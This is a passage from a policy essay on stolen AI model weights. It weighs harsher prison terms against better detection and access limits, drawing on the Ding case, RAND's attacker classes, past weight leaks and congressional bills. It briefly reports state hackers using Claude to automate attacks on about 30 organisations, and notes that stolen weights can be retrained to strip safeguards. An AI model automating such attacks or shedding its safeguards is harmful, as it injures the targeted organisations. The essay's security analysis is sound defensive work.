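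The sanctions freeze the five entities' assets in the United States and bar Americans from making significant investments in them. They should make other investors warier of founders who advertise a former employer's technology. Their direct effect on MiraclePlus depends on how much it relies on American money and partners, whereas Fujian Jinhua could not make chips without American equipment. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response.

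The government had first used the law that February, three years after it passed. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes that case, against a Russian broker known as Operation Zero and two others. The broker had obtained eight hacking tools that Peter Williams, the former general manager sentenced to 87 months in prison, stole from an American defence contractor. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) notes that the broker offers such tools to the Russian government.

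### How weights differ from earlier secrets

Ding spent about a year copying documents that a buyer would have needed skilled engineers to interpret. Model weights are a set of files that a thief can copy in hours. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, copying it would take

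(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours.

A buyer of stolen weights can use them almost at once. Running a large model requires suitable chips and some software, but the expensive training is already done. Soviet ministries that received stolen blueprints, by contrast, usually had to learn how to manufacture the product, and often failed. A buyer can also retrain the weights to remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

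Weights have some drawbacks for a thief. They are only a partial guide to building the next model, because they don't include the data and methods that produced them. They also lose commercial value quickly. A newer model may overtake a stolen one within a year, whereas the CIA expected Adolf Tolkachev's radar secrets to stay useful for at least eight to ten years. But if a stolen model is dangerous in itself, it will be just as capable of harm after its developer has released something better.

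The speed of AI progress also weakens any threat that depends on a trial. Ding's case took two and a half years from indictment to sentence. If he had taken weights, the buyer could have used them throughout that time.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Weights are exposed to employees and to hackers abroad because companies keep copies on the servers that run their models for customers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sorts possible attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. The last column of the table assesses how much the threat of prison matters to each class, based on the cases since 1946.

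| RAND's class | Rough resources | Likely effect of a prison threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person for several days; up to $1,000 | Some, if they expect to be caught |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One person for several weeks; up to $10,000 | Some, if police can reach them |
| 3. Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months; up to $1 million | Strongest for insiders, who have careers to lose |
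| 4. Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year; up to $10 million | Very little |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years; up to $1 billion | Almost none, except on agents they recruit |

RAND also defines five corresponding levels of security. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach the fifth, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

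Companies have since adopted parts of this approach. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state operations that specifically targeted the company. It therefore did not promise that its defences would hold against attackers in the two highest classes, and the threat of prison hardly applies to those attackers either.

AI may also be making the classes of attacker less distinct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of their attacks on about 30 organisations. RAND classifies attackers partly by how many experts they have, and a small group with capable AI agents may now need fewer.

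### Leaks and break-ins at AI companies

Weights have already leaked from companies that meant to limit who had them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not retrieve those that people had already downloaded. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

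Hackers have also broken into AI companies without taking weights, as far as anyone knows. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and did not tell the FBI. When a company does not report a break-in, the thief is less likely to be punished, however severe the legal penalty.

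No one has publicly traced any of these incidents to a foreign intelligence service. They are weak evidence about how often states try to steal weights, because a competent service would not post what it stole.

A state can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, developers train one model on another model's answers, which they can collect through ordinary customer accounts. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A heavier penalty for stealing weights might push some buyers towards distillation, which is slower and less complete but much safer for them.

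### What doubling the sentence would change

Prison is only part of the penalty in Becker's model. Let *S* be the cost of the prison term to the offender and *D* the cost of everything else that follows a conviction, such as disgrace, a lost career or deportation. The expected penalty is

*p* × (*D* + *S*).

Doubling the sentence adds at most *p* × *S*, while doubling the chance of capture adds *p* × (*D* + *S*), which is more whenever *D* is above zero. The difference is largest for people with a lot to lose besides their freedom.

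The next table applies this to an employee who takes a bribe to copy weights, an officer who hacks the company from his own country, and the intelligence service that wants the model. Every number is illustrative.

| | Bribed employee | Officer abroad | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the theft | $2 million | $50,000 in bonuses and promotion | $1 billion |
| Chance of punishment | 20% | 0.1% | 50% |
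| Cost of the prison term | $2 million | $3 million | None |
| Other costs | $3 million | None | $50 million from sanctions and expulsions |
| Expected penalty now | $1 million | $3,000 | $25 million |
| Expected penalty after doubling the sentence | $1.4 million | $6,000 | $25 million |

The employee's lowest acceptable bribe rises from $1 million to $1.4 million. That would put off a poorer buyer, but this employee would still take the $2 million. Doubling his chance of capture instead would raise the expected penalty to $2 million, leaving him no net gain from the bribe. The result depends on how much he fears prison. If he thought the original term was as bad as losing $8 million, he would refuse the bribe without any change in the law.

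The officer's expected penalty also doubles but remains trivial. If he had to meet an agent abroad and faced a 5 per cent chance of arrest, his expected penalty would be $150,000, three times his gain. A long sentence might therefore persuade him not to make a trip like Xu Yanjun's, but he could keep hacking from his desk.

Doubling the employee's sentence would cost the service at most another $400,000, or 0.04 per cent of the model's value. Penalties alone would deter the service only if exposure cost it about $2 billion. Better security more directly reduces the service's expected gain, which would fall from $900 million to $100 million if the chance of a successful theft fell from 90 to 10 per cent.

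### The case for stronger penalties

Longer sentences are most likely to deter insiders, because insiders live within reach of the courts and have well-paid careers to lose. Sentences for stealing technology secrets are also short enough that raising them might have some effect. If each additional year in prison deters less than the one before, as Nagin concluded, raising a sentence from one year to three is more promising than raising it from 30 to 60, the range that most arguments about classic espionage concern.

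A higher price also increases the buyer's risk, because larger payments leave more evidence. An intelligence service can easily afford another $400,000, but the employee has to receive and spend it without attracting attention. By raising the price, a more severe penalty could therefore raise the chance of capture.

Prosecutors also need something to offer an accomplice. David Zheng helped the FBI catch Xu in return for not being prosecuted, and in Taiwan Chen Li-ming identified another engineer who had leaked TSMC's secrets. An insider who expects to serve less than a year has little reason to inform on a foreign contact who might retaliate against his family. This argument supports a high maximum sentence with large reductions for cooperation. Any mandatory minimum would need an exception that lets judges go below it for people who help.

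In some countries, classifying an offence as more serious also gives investigators more powers, as in the German reform. The gain would be smaller in the United States, where prosecutors can already ask a judge to approve wiretaps in trade-secret cases.

### The case against relying on them

Even a very effective deterrent works only on average, whereas one successful theft is enough to lose the weights. Suppose that *n* employees can copy them and that each has a probability *a* of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

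1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft is 63 per cent. A harsher penalty that halved each person's probability would lower that to 39 per cent. Limiting access to 50 people under the original penalty would lower it to 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why RAND recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping fewer copies.

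Punishment cannot undo the loss. If Ding had given Google's files to someone while he was in China in December 2023, the FBI could not have recovered them by searching his house and seizing his passport in January. Nor could such steps recover weights that a thief had already sent to a server abroad. If a foreign intelligence service had directed the theft, its officers would be in their own country, where the FBI could not arrest them.

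Harsher penalties can also make thefts harder to discover by discouraging confession. The American spies interviewed for Project Slammer saw no safe way to confess, and an AI engineer who has shared a file with a friendly stranger may feel the same. If he stays silent, the stranger can use that first mistake to demand more, as reportedly happened to the Chinese official Ma. Taiwan's reduced sentences for people who surrender address this problem better than a longer maximum sentence does.

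AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent after the China Initiative and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers. The survey covered universities and its respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not hold for companies. But if suspicion drives skilled people out of American laboratories, some will legally take their knowledge to competitors.

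The easiest improvements in Ding's case were in detection rather than sentencing. Google had records of his laptop being in China while his badge was opening doors in California, but nobody compared the two. The investigator who called him in December accepted his word that he had deleted the files. Comparing the records or verifying the deletion would have made Ding more likely to be caught months or weeks before his flight.

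### Proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed changing the penalty, the burden of proof and the security around the weights. The 2025 House bill setting mandatory minimum sentences for economic espionage would not have lengthened Ding's sentence, because he was acquitted of that offence. Even if his espionage convictions had stood, the lowest sentencing guidelines range for helping a foreign government would have been only 15 to 21 months for a first offender.

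The 2026 bill that would remove the need to prove that the state controls a Chinese company could have made more difference. Ding was already talking to Rongshu when he began copying, so prosecutors might have shown that he intended to benefit a Chinese company without relying on his later meetings with officials. But an engineer who took files to an ordinary private employer in China could then face the same charge as someone working for Chinese intelligence.

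Prosecutors could also use export controls, which do not require proof that a foreign government would benefit. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would ban exports of American AI technology to China, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill would also restrict joint research, so it could punish much ordinary scientific work as well as theft.

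The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill of June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from foreign states, but would add no new punishment for theft. The guide would include how to detect insider threats and which parts of a model's development would be most damaging to lose.
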